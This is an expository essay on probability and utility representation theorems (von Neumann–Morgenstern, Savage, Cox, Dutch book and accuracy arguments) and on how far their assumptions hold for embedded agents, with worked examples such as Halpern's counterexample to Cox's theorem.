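# How well probability and utility representation theorems hold up for embedded agents

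## What the theorems promise, and agents inside the world they reason about

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, meaning anything that chooses between options, should choose when it does not know what will follow. The standard answer is that the agent should have degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability, and should take the option with the best outcomes on average, weighting each outcome by how likely the agent thinks it is. From the 1920s onwards, mathematicians, economists and philosophers looked for proofs that a rational agent must be like this. They started from requirements that seem easier to accept, such as that someone who prefers the train to the bus and the bus to a taxi should also prefer the train to a taxi. Many of their results are representation theorems, which are proofs that numbers of a certain kind can describe any ranking that meets certain axioms.

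Most of these proofs treat the agent as separate from the world it reasons about, but real agents, such as people and computer programs, are part of that world. They have limited memory and time, and other parts of the world can predict, copy or change them. They are called embedded agents, and whether a given theorem applies to them depends on what its proof assumes.

### One decision in numbers

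The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. It divides the problem into acts (what the walker can choose), states (what is true regardless of the choice) and outcomes (what the walker ends up with and cares about).

| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
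| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. The numbers inside the table are utilities, which measure how good each outcome is by the walker's preferences. The expected utility of an act is the sum of its utilities, each multiplied by the credence in that column. Taking the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. With these utilities, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility whenever the credence in rain is above one half.

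The order of the outcomes doesn't determine which act is better. If the utilities are changed to 4 for encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for free, the order stays the same, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4. The choice therefore also depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. Changing the zero point or the unit doesn't affect it. If every utility in the original table is doubled and then increased by 3, the two acts score 13 and 11, and taking the umbrella is still better. Mathematicians call this kind of change a positive linear transformation, and converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is another example.

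Credences attach to propositions, which are sets of possibilities. The umbrella problem has four possibilities (rain or no rain, with or without the umbrella), and "it rains" is the set of the two rainy ones. Four possibilities make sixteen sets, which form an algebra of propositions, a collection closed under "and", "or" and "not". Credences obey the probability laws if none is negative, if the proposition that covers every possibility gets 1, and if the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the two credences whenever A and B cannot both be true. The table fixes credences for only four of the sixteen propositions: rain, no rain, the certain one and the impossible one. It gives no credence for "the walker takes the umbrella". Some of the theorems need a credence for that proposition, and others cannot assign it one.

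### From a ranking back to numbers

In the umbrella problem, the choice followed from given credences and utilities. The theorems go in the opposite direction, as Easwaran (2014) points out in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*. They start with the agent's preference relation, which is its ranking of options, and derive credences and utilities from it.

*On expected utility, part 4* (Carlsmith, 2022) describes a way to derive numerical credences and utilities from an agent's choices. Suppose the walker can choose between getting an ice cream if it rains and getting one if someone draws a red ball from an urn. If she picks the rain when half the balls are red, picks the urn when 70% are, and is indifferent when 60% are, her credence in rain is 0.6. Utilities are derived similarly. If being dry but encumbered is worth exactly as much to her as an even chance of being wet or being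 dry and free, its utility is halfway between those of the other two outcomes. Carlsmith notes that the prize must be equally welcome whether or not the event occurs. Ice cream would not work for a bet on whether the agent's last sandwich contained poison, because she would probably want it less if she had been poisoned.

A representation theorem proves that this kind of measurement is possible for any ranking that satisfies certain axioms. It shows that some set of numbers reproduces each such ranking, and how much freedom is left in choosing the numbers. When the options are acts, reproducing the ranking means that the agent prefers A to B if and only if A has the higher expected utility.

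The simplest theorem of this kind involves no uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states it for a finite set of options. Numbers can be assigned to the options so that their order matches the ranking if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if A is at least as good as C whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C. To find the numbers, count how many options each option is at least as good as, including itself. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A's count includes every option in B's, so A's number is at least as high. If A is not at least as good as B, then by completeness B is better than A. B's count then includes every option in A's, plus B itself, so B's number is higher. For the walker's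 outcomes, the numbers are 1, 2 and 3.

Uniqueness is weak here, since 1, 2 and 300 would represent the ranking equally well. Expected utility requires the gaps between utilities to be meaningful, so the larger theorems use rankings of more than plain outcomes: gambles for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, acts for Leonard Savage, and propositions for Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker. These theorems need stronger axioms and determine the numbers more narrowly, though to different degrees.

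Even in the tightest result, the numbers are unique only given a decision rule and the assumption that credences are probabilities, as Elliott (2017) stresses in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, show how different the numbers can be without those conditions. Suppose we replace every credence p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2. The walker's 0.6 for rain becomes 0.5 and her 0.4 for no rain becomes −1/3. These are not probabilities, since one is negative and they do not sum to 1, but they put every proposition in the same order as before. If the walker turns each new number f into 1 − 1/(f + 2) before multiplying by utility, she gets 0.6 and 0.4 back and makes all the same choices, so observing her choices could not distinguish the two descriptions.

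### Two uses of a theorem

If an agent satisfies the axioms, an observer might conclude that the numbers in the theorem describe what the agent believes and wants. A philosopher might draw the more ambitious conclusion that everyone ought to have probabilistic credences and maximize expected utility, because everyone ought to satisfy the axioms. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, calls the first use of the theorem interpretive and the second normative.

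The normative argument has three premises, in a version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from the philosopher Lyle Zynda. The first is that rational preferences obey the axioms. The second, which is the only one the theorems prove, is that an agent whose preferences obey the axioms can be represented as an expected utility maximizer with probabilistic credences. The third is that an agent that can be represented this way really has those credences and maximizes expected utility.

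Meacham and Weisberg object to the last of these. They note that a cash machine can behave like a tireless human bank teller without being one. Their other example is Jones, who has a glass of old whisky in front of him. Drinking it has the highest expected utility of all his options, but he pours it down the sink. If the rest of his behaviour fits the pattern of some puritan who maximizes expected utility, Jones has broken no axiom, even though he has failed to do what his own beliefs and desires recommend. Buchak explains how this can happen by distinguishing two meanings of "maximize expected utility". It can mean "given the utilities you have, maximize their expectation", or it can mean "be such that there are some utilities whose expectation you maximize". The axioms are equivalent only to the second, weaker demand.

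One way to close the gap is to say that having certain credences and utilities is largely a matter of having the preferences that go with them. Elliott, who has some sympathy for this view, calls it preference functionalism. The boldest version rules out a case like Jones's, because if he pours away the whisky, he did not want it. Meacham and Weisberg respond with a dilemma. If the link between preference and belief is an empirical claim, ordinary psychology counts against it, since many people who know that cockroaches are harmless still leave the room to avoid one. If the link is a definition, every agent that satisfies the axioms automatically maximizes expected utility, so the advice to do so is empty.

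The dilemma seriously weakens the normative use of the theorems. It matters much less to an observer who only wants to predict an agent's choices, because the agent only has to behave as if it had the probabilities and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg object that a theorem with an "as if" conclusion adds nothing, since the axioms already fix what the preferences must be like. That seems right about justification, but the observer still gains a short list of numbers that can replace a very long list of choices.

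### Axioms of rationality and axioms the proof needs

The observer and the philosopher both need the axioms to hold, but some axioms are structural, meaning that they are there to make the proof work and are not about rationality. For example, even with the walker's utilities fixed, her preference for taking the umbrella shows only that her credence in rain is above one half. To pin it down to 0.6, she needs many more options, such as bets on urns with every proportion of red balls. An axiom that guarantees such a supply of options is structural.

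Suppes (1974), in *The Measurement of Belief*, argues that a person is not irrational for having few options. Savage defends one axiom that requires a rich set of possibilities by asking the agent to imagine long runs of coin tosses, but in one of Suppes's examples, this doesn't help a patient who must decide on major surgery. Suppes offers two tests for separating axioms of pure rationality from those that also assume something about the agent's surroundings. The first is that an axiom of pure rationality should still hold when some of the possible states are removed. Transitivity passes, because a rule that holds for every three options also holds for every three that remain, whereas "there is always a finer way to divide up the possibilities" can fail. The second test is whether the axiom follows from the existence of the numerical representation it helps to prove. If it does not, it assumes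 something extra about the agent's surroundings.

Suppes shows that Savage's theorem fails without its structural axioms, because some rankings obey all the remaining axioms and still have no numbers that represent them. For finite problems, the logician Dana Scott found a condition on comparative belief that is both necessary and sufficient for a numerical representation, but checking it means comparing longer and longer lists of propositions as the problem grows. Ten basic possibilities already give 1,024 propositions and more than half a million pairs.

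Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, sorts axioms more finely, into three tiers according to how they are justified. The top tier holds axioms whose violation gets the agent exploited. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea, water to coffee and tea to water. If she is holding tea, she will swap it for coffee, swap the coffee for water, and then pay a penny to swap the water for tea, which leaves her with the drink she started with and a penny less. This is called a money pump. The corresponding trap for beliefs is a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together lose money however things turn out. The middle tier holds axioms whose violation merely looks wrong. Demski puts the assumptions of Richard Cox's derivation of probability there, along with von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which he suspects somebody could move to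 the top tier. The bottom tier holds axioms that are included only because the proof needs them.

These sortings can differ, as they do for completeness. Completeness passes both of Suppes's tests, because any two real numbers can be ranked and removing states from a complete ranking leaves it complete. Demski nevertheless puts it at the bottom, because he thinks rationality does not require an agent to have an opinion on every pair of options, only that it could fill in the gaps without breaking the rules that rationality does impose. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* reports this as the majority view. Where an axiom belongs is therefore partly a matter of judgement. If it belongs in the bottom tier, an agent that violates it has done nothing wrong, but the theorem does not apply to that agent.

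### Agents outside their world and agents inside it

Besides their explicit axioms, the theorems rest on implicit assumptions about what an agent and a world are. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, illustrates these with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He acts on it only through the controller and observes it only through the screen, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. To choose well, he only has to go through the possible inputs and pick the one with the best result.

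Emmy acts in the real world and is part of it. Her choice of action is a fact about that world, and she will take only one action, so it is unclear what it would mean to put the others into a function and compare the results. She is smaller than the world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so she can study and change herself, and other things can change her too.

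Demski and Garrabrant list four features of an embedded agent: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of parts like those of its environment. They warn against treating the four as separate. An environment much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, making it unclear where the agent's output channel ends. Their model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learner, which weighs every environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI, so AIXI is not part of any environment it considers.

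The walker with the umbrella stands where Alexei stands. She picks a row, the weather settles the column, and the table has no entry for the brain that does the picking. Six conditions hold for an agent in this position, and the derivations of probability and expected utility lean on them in different combinations:

- Unlimited reasoning: the agent sees every logical consequence of its beliefs, at no cost in time or memory.
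- States independent of acts: which state of the world holds does not depend on what the agent chooses.
- No beliefs about its own choice: while it deliberates, the agent has no credence about which option it will take.
- Beliefs that do not affect their own truth: the chance that a proposition is true stays the same whatever credence the agent has in it.
- A single agent at a single place: exactly one agent makes the choice, and it knows who, where and when it is.
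- A model that contains the world: the true world, in full detail, is among the possibilities that the agent considers.

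## Deriving probability from rules for consistent belief: Cox

In 1946 Richard Cox, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, published a derivation of the probability laws that uses only beliefs, not choices or bets. He expanded it into a book, *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961). Cox considered an agent that assigns each proposition a number for how strongly it believes it. He concluded that if these numbers respect ordinary logic, they must be probabilities, possibly on an unusual scale. The argument doesn't involve acts, so it doesn't matter whether the agent's choices affect the state of the world. The argument does depend on how well the agent reasons and how many different beliefs it has.

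The AI researcher Peter Cheeseman called Cox's theorem the "strongest argument for use of standard (Bayesian) probability theory". According to *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026), anyone who accepts Cox's assumptions is in effect forced to accept probability. Researchers took about fifty years to establish exactly what those assumptions are.

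### Cox's two functions

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (1999), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, writes Bel(V | U) for how strongly an agent believes V on the supposition that U is true. Cox assumes that this is a real number for every pair of propositions, as long as U is possible. He does not assume that the numbers lie between 0 and 1 or that they add up in any particular way. He does assume that two functions connect them:

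- Negation: Bel(not V | U) = S(Bel(V | U)). How strongly the agent believes V settles how strongly it believes "not V".
- Conjunction: Bel(V and V′ | U) = F(Bel(V′ | V and U), Bel(V | U)). To judge whether it will be both rainy and windy, the walker judges how likely rain is, then how likely wind is if it rains, and F combines the two answers.

Probabilities fit this pattern, with S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy. If the walker gives 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to wind given rain, she gives 0.3 to both. The squares of probabilities fit it too. If she reports those instead, rain gets 0.36 and no rain gets 0.16. F is still multiplication, but S(x) is now (1 − √x)². Cox's theorem therefore concludes only that Bel is isomorphic to a probability, meaning that some one-to-one relabelling of the numbers turns them into probabilities. In this example, the relabelling is taking square roots.

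### From nested propositions to the product and sum rules

The proof begins by working out one belief in two ways. Suppose the walker has lost her phone, and take four propositions, each narrower than the one before: the phone is in the city (U₁), in her office building (U₂), on the third floor of that building (U₃), and in the meeting room on that floor (U₄). Let x = Bel(U₄ | U₃), y = Bel(U₃ | U₂) and z = Bel(U₂ | U₁). To find Bel(U₄ | U₁), she can combine the building and the floor into F(y, z) and then bring in the room, which gives F(x, F(y, z)). She can also combine the floor and the room into F(x, y) and then bring in the building, which gives F(F(x, y), z). Both are her belief that the phone is in the meeting room, given that it is in the city, so

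F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

Mathematicians call a function with this property associative. Cox showed that if an associative F is also smooth enough (he required continuous second derivatives), it is multiplication in disguise. Apart from a constant, there is a function f such that f(F(x, y)) = f(x) × f(y). For example, F(x, y) = xy/(x + y − xy) does not look like multiplication, since it combines 1/2 and 1/2 into 1/3. But the function f(x) = e^(1 − 1/x) turns 1/2 into 1/e and 1/3 into 1/e², which is 1/e times 1/e. If we replace every number Bel with p = f(Bel), the new numbers obey the product rule:

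p(V and V′ | U) = p(V′ | V and U) × p(V | U).

That leaves negation. From here on, S stands for the negation function on the new scale. Negating a proposition twice gives the original proposition back, so S(S(x)) = x. A second equation comes from the belief that the phone is in the building but not on the third floor. This time, let y be the walker's belief that it is in the building and x her belief that it is on the third floor, both given that it is in the city. If she starts with the building, the answer is y × S(x/y), because x/y is her belief in the third floor given the building. If she starts with "not on the third floor", the answer is S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)), because S(y)/S(x) is her belief that the phone is outside the building given that it is not on the third floor. The two answers must agree:

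y × S(x/y) = S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)).

*Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (Terenin and Draper, 2015) finishes the argument by raising every p to a fixed power, chosen so that S(1/2) = 1/2. This preserves the product rule and leaves S(x) = 1 − x as the only solution.

The sum rule follows for any V and V′ that cannot both be true. By the product rule, p(neither) = p(not V) × (1 − p(V′ | not V)) = p(not V) − p(V′), where the last step holds because V′ implies not V. Since "V or V′" is the negation of "neither", p(V or V′) = 1 − p(neither) = p(V) + p(V′).

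### The gap in the proof

The existence of S and F does not guarantee that beliefs can be relabelled as probabilities. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade described an agent that believes a conjunction exactly as strongly as the weaker of the two beliefs that go into it, so F(x, y) is the minimum of x and y, while S(x) = 1 − x. The minimum is associative, but no relabelling f can turn it into multiplication if the agent has more than two degrees of belief. Since the minimum of x and x is x, f(x) × f(x) would have to equal f(x), which is true only when f(x) is 0 or 1. Cox's smoothness requirement excludes this agent because the minimum has a kink where x = y.

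Halpern found an agent that smoothness does not rule out. The argument about the phone shows that F is associative for triples x, y, z that occur together in some chain of nested propositions. If the agent distinguishes only finitely many possibilities, only finitely many triples occur, and the argument does not show that F is associative for the rest. Halpern's example has twelve possibilities in four groups of three. Each possibility has a weight, and dividing weights gives ordinary probabilities, such as 3/(3 + 2) = 3/5 in the top row.

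| Possibilities | Weights | First, given the first two | First two, given all three | First, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 8 (× 10⁴) | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 3, 8, 8 (× 10⁸) | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 3, 2, 14 (× 10¹⁸) | 3/5 | 5/19 | 3/19, changed to (3 − δ)/19 |

Halpern then moves a tiny amount δ of weight from possibility 10 to possibility 11 whenever the agent's supposition leaves 10, 11 and 12 all open. This changes only the last entry in the table. The 5/19 beside it stays the same because the combined weight of 10 and 11 doesn't change, and the 3/5 stays the same because supposing "10 or 11" rules out 12.

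In each row, F must combine the first two fractions into the third. The top row gives F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11, and the second gives F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19. Associativity would then require F(3/5, 5/19) = F(3/11, 11/19). But the bottom row gives F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19, and the row above it gives F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19. So no associative F fits this agent, and Halpern proves that no relabelling makes its beliefs obey the product rule. The argument about the phone does not rule this out, because the three fractions never occur together in a single chain.

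The agent is otherwise well behaved. S(x) is 1 − x, beliefs in incompatible propositions add up, and F can be infinitely differentiable and strictly increasing for positive inputs. On any one supposition, the agent's beliefs obey the probability laws, but its beliefs on different suppositions don't fit together as those laws require. With nothing supposed, its belief in possibility 10 is (3 − δ)/5 of its belief in "10 or 11", but when it supposes "10 or 11", its belief in 10 is 3/5. Since δ can be as small as we like, an observer who treated this agent as probabilistic would make almost no mistakes. Halpern conjectures that every agent that satisfies Cox's assumptions is close to a probabilistic one, though he has no definition of "close". The example therefore counts more against the claim that consistency requires probability than against the use of probability as a description.

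Halpern first presented the example in 1996. Snow (1998), in *On the Correctness and Reasonableness of Cox's Theorem for Finite Domains*, replied that Cox had explicitly assumed that F is associative for all numbers, which rules out the example. Halpern conceded the point in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, so Cox's original theorem survives, but it relies on a stronger assumption than many readers noticed. Later accounts often leave this assumption out. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) lists three assumptions for Cox's theorem, all of which Halpern's agent satisfies: real-valued degrees of belief, agreement with classical logic, and identical results from equivalent lines of reasoning.

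### Repairs and their prices

Cox's own solution was to assume that the equations hold everywhere. Halpern shows that associativity of F on the whole scale is not enough, and that both equations for S must hold there too. With these assumptions, the theorem covers agents that distinguish only finitely many possibilities. But it is hard to see why an agent should satisfy them. The argument about the phone gives a reason for F to be associative only when the three beliefs can occur together. Assuming associativity everywhere is also close to assuming the conclusion, since a smooth associative F is already multiplication once beliefs are rescaled. Norton argues more broadly in *Not Bayes* that the derivation by Cox and the physicist E. T. Jaynes builds the rules of probability into its assumptions.

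The mathematician Jeff Paris instead assumed that the agent has enough beliefs to fill the gaps. His density condition is that for any three numbers between 0 and 1, some chain of nested propositions has values of x, y and z as close to those numbers as we like. Since F is continuous, it must then be associative everywhere. But this condition requires infinitely many propositions, so, as Terenin and Draper point out, a theorem that uses it does not apply to a roll of two dice, which has only 36 outcomes.

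Imaginary coin tosses can supply the missing propositions. Halpern also proves a version of the theorem that adds an endless series of fair tosses to the dice and assumes that the agent's beliefs extend to them without breaking any of the rules. Savage uses a similar device, and Suppes's objection about the surgery patient applies equally here. The assumption also excludes some agents, including Halpern's twelve-possibility agent. If that agent's beliefs could be extended in this way, they would be relabelled probabilities, which they are not.

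Terenin and Draper replace the coins with repetitions of the original problem. They require that whenever an agent has beliefs about one roll of the dice, the same rules work for two independent rolls, and therefore for any number. With three independent copies of Halpern's problem, we can put 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in a single chain, which forces F to be associative for them. This requirement seems more natural than density and covers the dice, but the agent still has to extend its beliefs to an unlimited series of imaginary rolls.

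Halpern's reply to Snow also includes a version in which no single problem has to be infinite. It assumes one Bel, F and S for a family of problems, and requires only that the family as a whole satisfy the density condition. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, gives a reason to want this, arguing that a system of reasoning as general as logic should at least handle three unrelated propositions with arbitrary degrees of plausibility. That is a good argument for someone designing a general method of reasoning, but it has much less force when applied to a controller that only ever judges which of four valves is stuck.

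In a later paper, *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017), Van Horn drops F and S altogether. He starts from the plausibility of a proposition A given a premise X, which need not be a number, and asks it to keep four features of propositional logic:

- Logically equivalent formulas are interchangeable.
- Defining a new symbol does not change the plausibility of anything that does not mention it.
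- Adding irrelevant information to the premise changes nothing.
- If X guarantees that B is true whenever A is, but not the reverse, then B is strictly more plausible than A.

To prove his theorem, Van Horn defines a new symbol for each way in which X could be true. The first two requirements then reduce every question to whether one of the first m of n mutually exclusive cases is true. Adding an irrelevant choice between k options turns m cases out of n into km out of kn without changing the plausibility, so the plausibility depends only on the ratio m/n. By the last requirement, a larger ratio means a higher plausibility. The plausibility of A given X is therefore the number of ways in which A and X can both be true, divided by the number of ways in which X can be true. For example, if a die has landed on an odd number, "1 or 2" has plausibility 1/3.

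This covers finite problems, but the agent cannot choose its credences. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had rejected this way of counting because an agent using it would never learn from experience. If nothing in the premise connects one day with another, the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow is still 1/2 after a thousand sunrises. Van Horn answers that background knowledge belongs in the premise, for example as a list of hypotheses about how often the sun rises. This lets the agent learn, but someone has to decide which hypotheses to list, and different lists give different predictions. The theorem also requires infinitely many degrees of plausibility, because a chain of propositions in which each implies the next, but not the reverse, can be as long as we like, and every proposition in it must have a different plausibility.

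### What to check in an agent

Cox's theorem covers an agent only if all its beliefs lie on a single scale, so that it can rank any two propositions. The statistician Glenn Shafer rejects this requirement because he thinks that fully describing someone's opinion takes one number for belief and another for doubt. A person who knows nothing about the star Sirius might have little belief that there is life around it and little belief that there isn't. Shafer adds that splitting credence equally is not a good way to express ignorance, because it gives 1/2 to life if the options are "life" and "no life", but 1/3 if they are "life", "planets without life" and "no planets". Van Horn replies in his 2003 paper that the answers may differ because the longer list contains extra information, that life requires planets. Even if he is right about what an ignorant person should do, an agent that keeps belief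 and doubt separate has no function S, so the theorem does not apply to it. One way to test for this is to find two propositions that the agent believes equally and check whether it believes their negations equally.

The agent also has to reason by classical logic, in which every proposition is either true or false. Colyvan (2004), in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem*, argues that because of this requirement, the theorem cannot show that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. The equation S(S(x)) = x, for instance, relies on "not not V" being the same proposition as V. Some mathematicians count a statement as true only if there is a proof of it, and for them, refuting "not V" does not establish V. Vague statements may not fit classical logic either. "Jim is tall" may be only partly true, whereas "Jim is over six feet tall" is true or false even if nobody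 has measured him. Van Horn suggests replacing the vague statement with a proposition that is definitely true or false, such as "Mary said that Jim is tall".

Cox's set-up requires equal belief in equivalent sentences, because sentences that are true in exactly the same possibilities count as one proposition and can have only one number. An agent can easily treat "if it rains, the match is off" and "if the match is on, it isn't raining" alike, but it may not notice that two long formulas are equivalent. To get every case right, it would need part of what philosophers call logical omniscience.

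Finally, the agent needs enough distinct degrees of belief. Suppose it grades propositions as impossible, unlikely, even, likely or certain, and rates heads on a fair coin as even. Two heads in a row must rank lower, so it rates that as unlikely. Three in a row must rank lower still, but the only grade left is impossible, and three heads in a row is possible. Adding more grades only postpones the problem, so a machine with finite memory cannot avoid it this way.

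## Deriving probability from avoiding sure loss or needless inaccuracy: de Finetti and Joyce

A controller that only judges which of four valves is stuck may have too few beliefs for Cox's theorem, but if those beliefs violate the probability laws, some set of bets will guarantee it a loss. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, separately derived the laws from this vulnerability in the 1920s and 1930s. Their argument treats credences as prices for bets. Three bets are enough to exploit any violation, so the agent doesn't need an unlimited supply of propositions. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce published a version in which the agent loses accuracy instead of money.

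### Prices that guarantee a loss

Suppose the walker has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. A bookie offers her two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If her credences set her prices, she will buy or sell either ticket for 60 cents. The bookie sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.4, the bookie would buy both tickets from her for 80 cents and collect $1, and she would again lose 20 cents.

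The Dutch book theorem generalizes the example: if an agent's prices violate the probability laws, some set of bets at those prices loses money however things turn out. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* proves it one law at a time. An agent with a negative price for a ticket will pay someone to take it, and loses more if the ticket wins. An agent that prices a certain truth at 90 cents will sell a ticket on it for 90 cents and then have to pay out $1. If its price is above $1, it will buy the ticket and get back less than it paid.

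The argument for the sum rule uses three bets. Suppose the walker has credence 0.3 that her lost phone is in her office and 0.2 that it is in her car, but 0.6 that it is in one or the other. The bookie sells her a ticket on "office or car" and buys from her one ticket on "office" and one on "car".

| Her gain or loss in dollars | Office | Car | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "office or car" for 0.60 | +0.40 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
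| Sells "office" for 0.30 | −0.70 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Sells "car" for 0.20 | +0.20 | −0.80 | +0.20 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The joint ticket wins exactly when one of the separate tickets does, so the payouts always cancel and only the prices affect her total. If two incompatible propositions have prices p and q, and "one or the other" has price r, she loses r − (p + q) whenever r is greater than p + q. If r is less than p + q, the bookie reverses every trade and she loses the difference.

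John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved the converse in 1955, that no Dutch book is possible if the prices obey the probability laws. When prices are probabilities, each bet has an expected value of zero, so any finite set of bets does too. A set that lost money in every case would have a negative expected value. As Hájek points out, without the converse the theorem would give nobody a reason to obey the probability laws, because obeying them might not prevent a sure loss.

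### From a sure loss to a fault in belief

So far, this result is only about prices. It shows a fault in the walker's beliefs only if her credences set her prices, and in some ordinary cases they shouldn't. A stranded traveller who has 70 cents and needs $1 for the bus may sensibly spend all of it on an even chance of a dollar. Stating the bets in utility instead of money would avoid this problem, but the Dutch book would then add little. We usually measure utility through a representation theorem, and Hájek points out that such a theorem already provides an argument for probabilities.

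Bets that nobody can settle cause a different problem. Shafer's person who knows nothing about Sirius might price tickets on "life" and "no life" at 20 cents each. A bookie who buys both for 40 cents will collect $1 only if somebody finds out which ticket won. The philosopher Brian Weatherson has argued that the outcomes of bets must be verified, and that classical logic is therefore the wrong logic for these arguments. On his view, people whose credences in a proposition and its negation add up to less than 1 need not face a sure loss. The walker still does, having paid $1.20 for tickets that can never return more than $1.

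The walker must also value a set of bets at the sum of what she would pay for each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that the agent considers every bet in these books fair, and the loss appears only when we add the bets up. Hájek gives a case where adding them up is a mistake. He is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates his betting on politics, so placing the first bet makes him less likely to win the second. Excluding bets that interfere with each other doesn't solve the problem, since an agent might violate the probability axioms only in propositions of that kind.

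The problem is worse for infinite sets of bets. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve, who must leave Eden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever else she takes, she does better by also taking any particular piece, but if she takes them all, she is expelled. This undermines the Dutch book argument for the sum rule over infinitely many propositions, which requires infinitely many bets, whereas the argument for the finite rule requires only three.

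The bets must also not affect whether the propositions are true. If the walker bets that she will be home by six, she may walk faster, and the price she will pay for the ticket will then differ from the credence she had before it was offered. The same problem arises without a bet when a credence affects whether its own proposition is true, as when an insomniac's confidence that she will sleep helps her sleep.

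Most accounts add the condition that the bookie knows no more than the agent, since anyone can lose to a bookie who has already seen the result. According to Hájek, the theorem doesn't need this condition. A bookie with inside knowledge can profit in the outcome he knows to be actual, whereas a Dutch book profits in every possible outcome. But the condition matters to an observer who has only a record of an agent's losses, because without it the observer can't tell whether the agent was inconsistent or just less well informed than the bookie.

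One objection is that few people meet such a bookie, and the walker could refuse to bet. Ramsey's answer, which the philosopher Brian Skyrms later developed, is that the loss only illustrates an inconsistency in how she values the bets. The two weather tickets together are worth exactly $1, but she values them at $1.20 because she looks at them separately. That seems the best reading of the argument, but like Cox's theorem, it requires a good deal of logical omniscience. An agent is exposed to a sure loss in the same way if it has a credence below 1 in a mathematical theorem it hasn't yet proved.

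### Sure gains

*Scotching Dutch Books?* (Hájek, 2005) reverses the argument. The walker thinks 60 cents is a fair price for selling a ticket as well as for buying one. If she sells both weather tickets, she receives $1.20, pays out $1 and is 20 cents richer whatever happens. Any agent whose prices violate the probability laws can find bets that it considers fair and that together guarantee a gain, by taking the bookie's side of a Dutch book. An agent that obeys the laws can't, because bets at its fair prices have a total expected value of zero. The possibility of a sure gain therefore looks like as good a reason to break the laws as the possibility of a sure loss is to obey them.

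Hájek's own reply is that agents accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Suppose the walker has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, which are coherent (they obey the probability laws). If someone offers her the two tickets for 50 and 30 cents, she will buy both and make a sure 20 cents. So once we count favourable bets, coherent agents can have sure gains, just as incoherent agents can. But only incoherent agents can have sure losses, because when credences are coherent, a set of bets that are all fair or favourable never has a negative expected value.

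This repairs the logic of the argument, but it doesn't show that incoherent agents will do badly in practice. The walker with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 might do quite well if the local bookies are careless.

### Inaccuracy instead of money

If it is wrong to have a credence of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation, it should be wrong even for someone who never bets. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) looks for the fault in the credences' accuracy. He treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. An estimate, unlike a guess, is better the closer it is to the actual value.

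Suppose we measure inaccuracy by squared error. If it rains, the walker's inaccuracy is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If it stays dry, the two terms swap and the total is still 0.52. With a credence of 0.5 in each, her inaccuracy would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. She can therefore tell, without knowing whether it will rain, that these credences are more accurate than her own. One set of credences dominates another when it is more accurate in every possible case.

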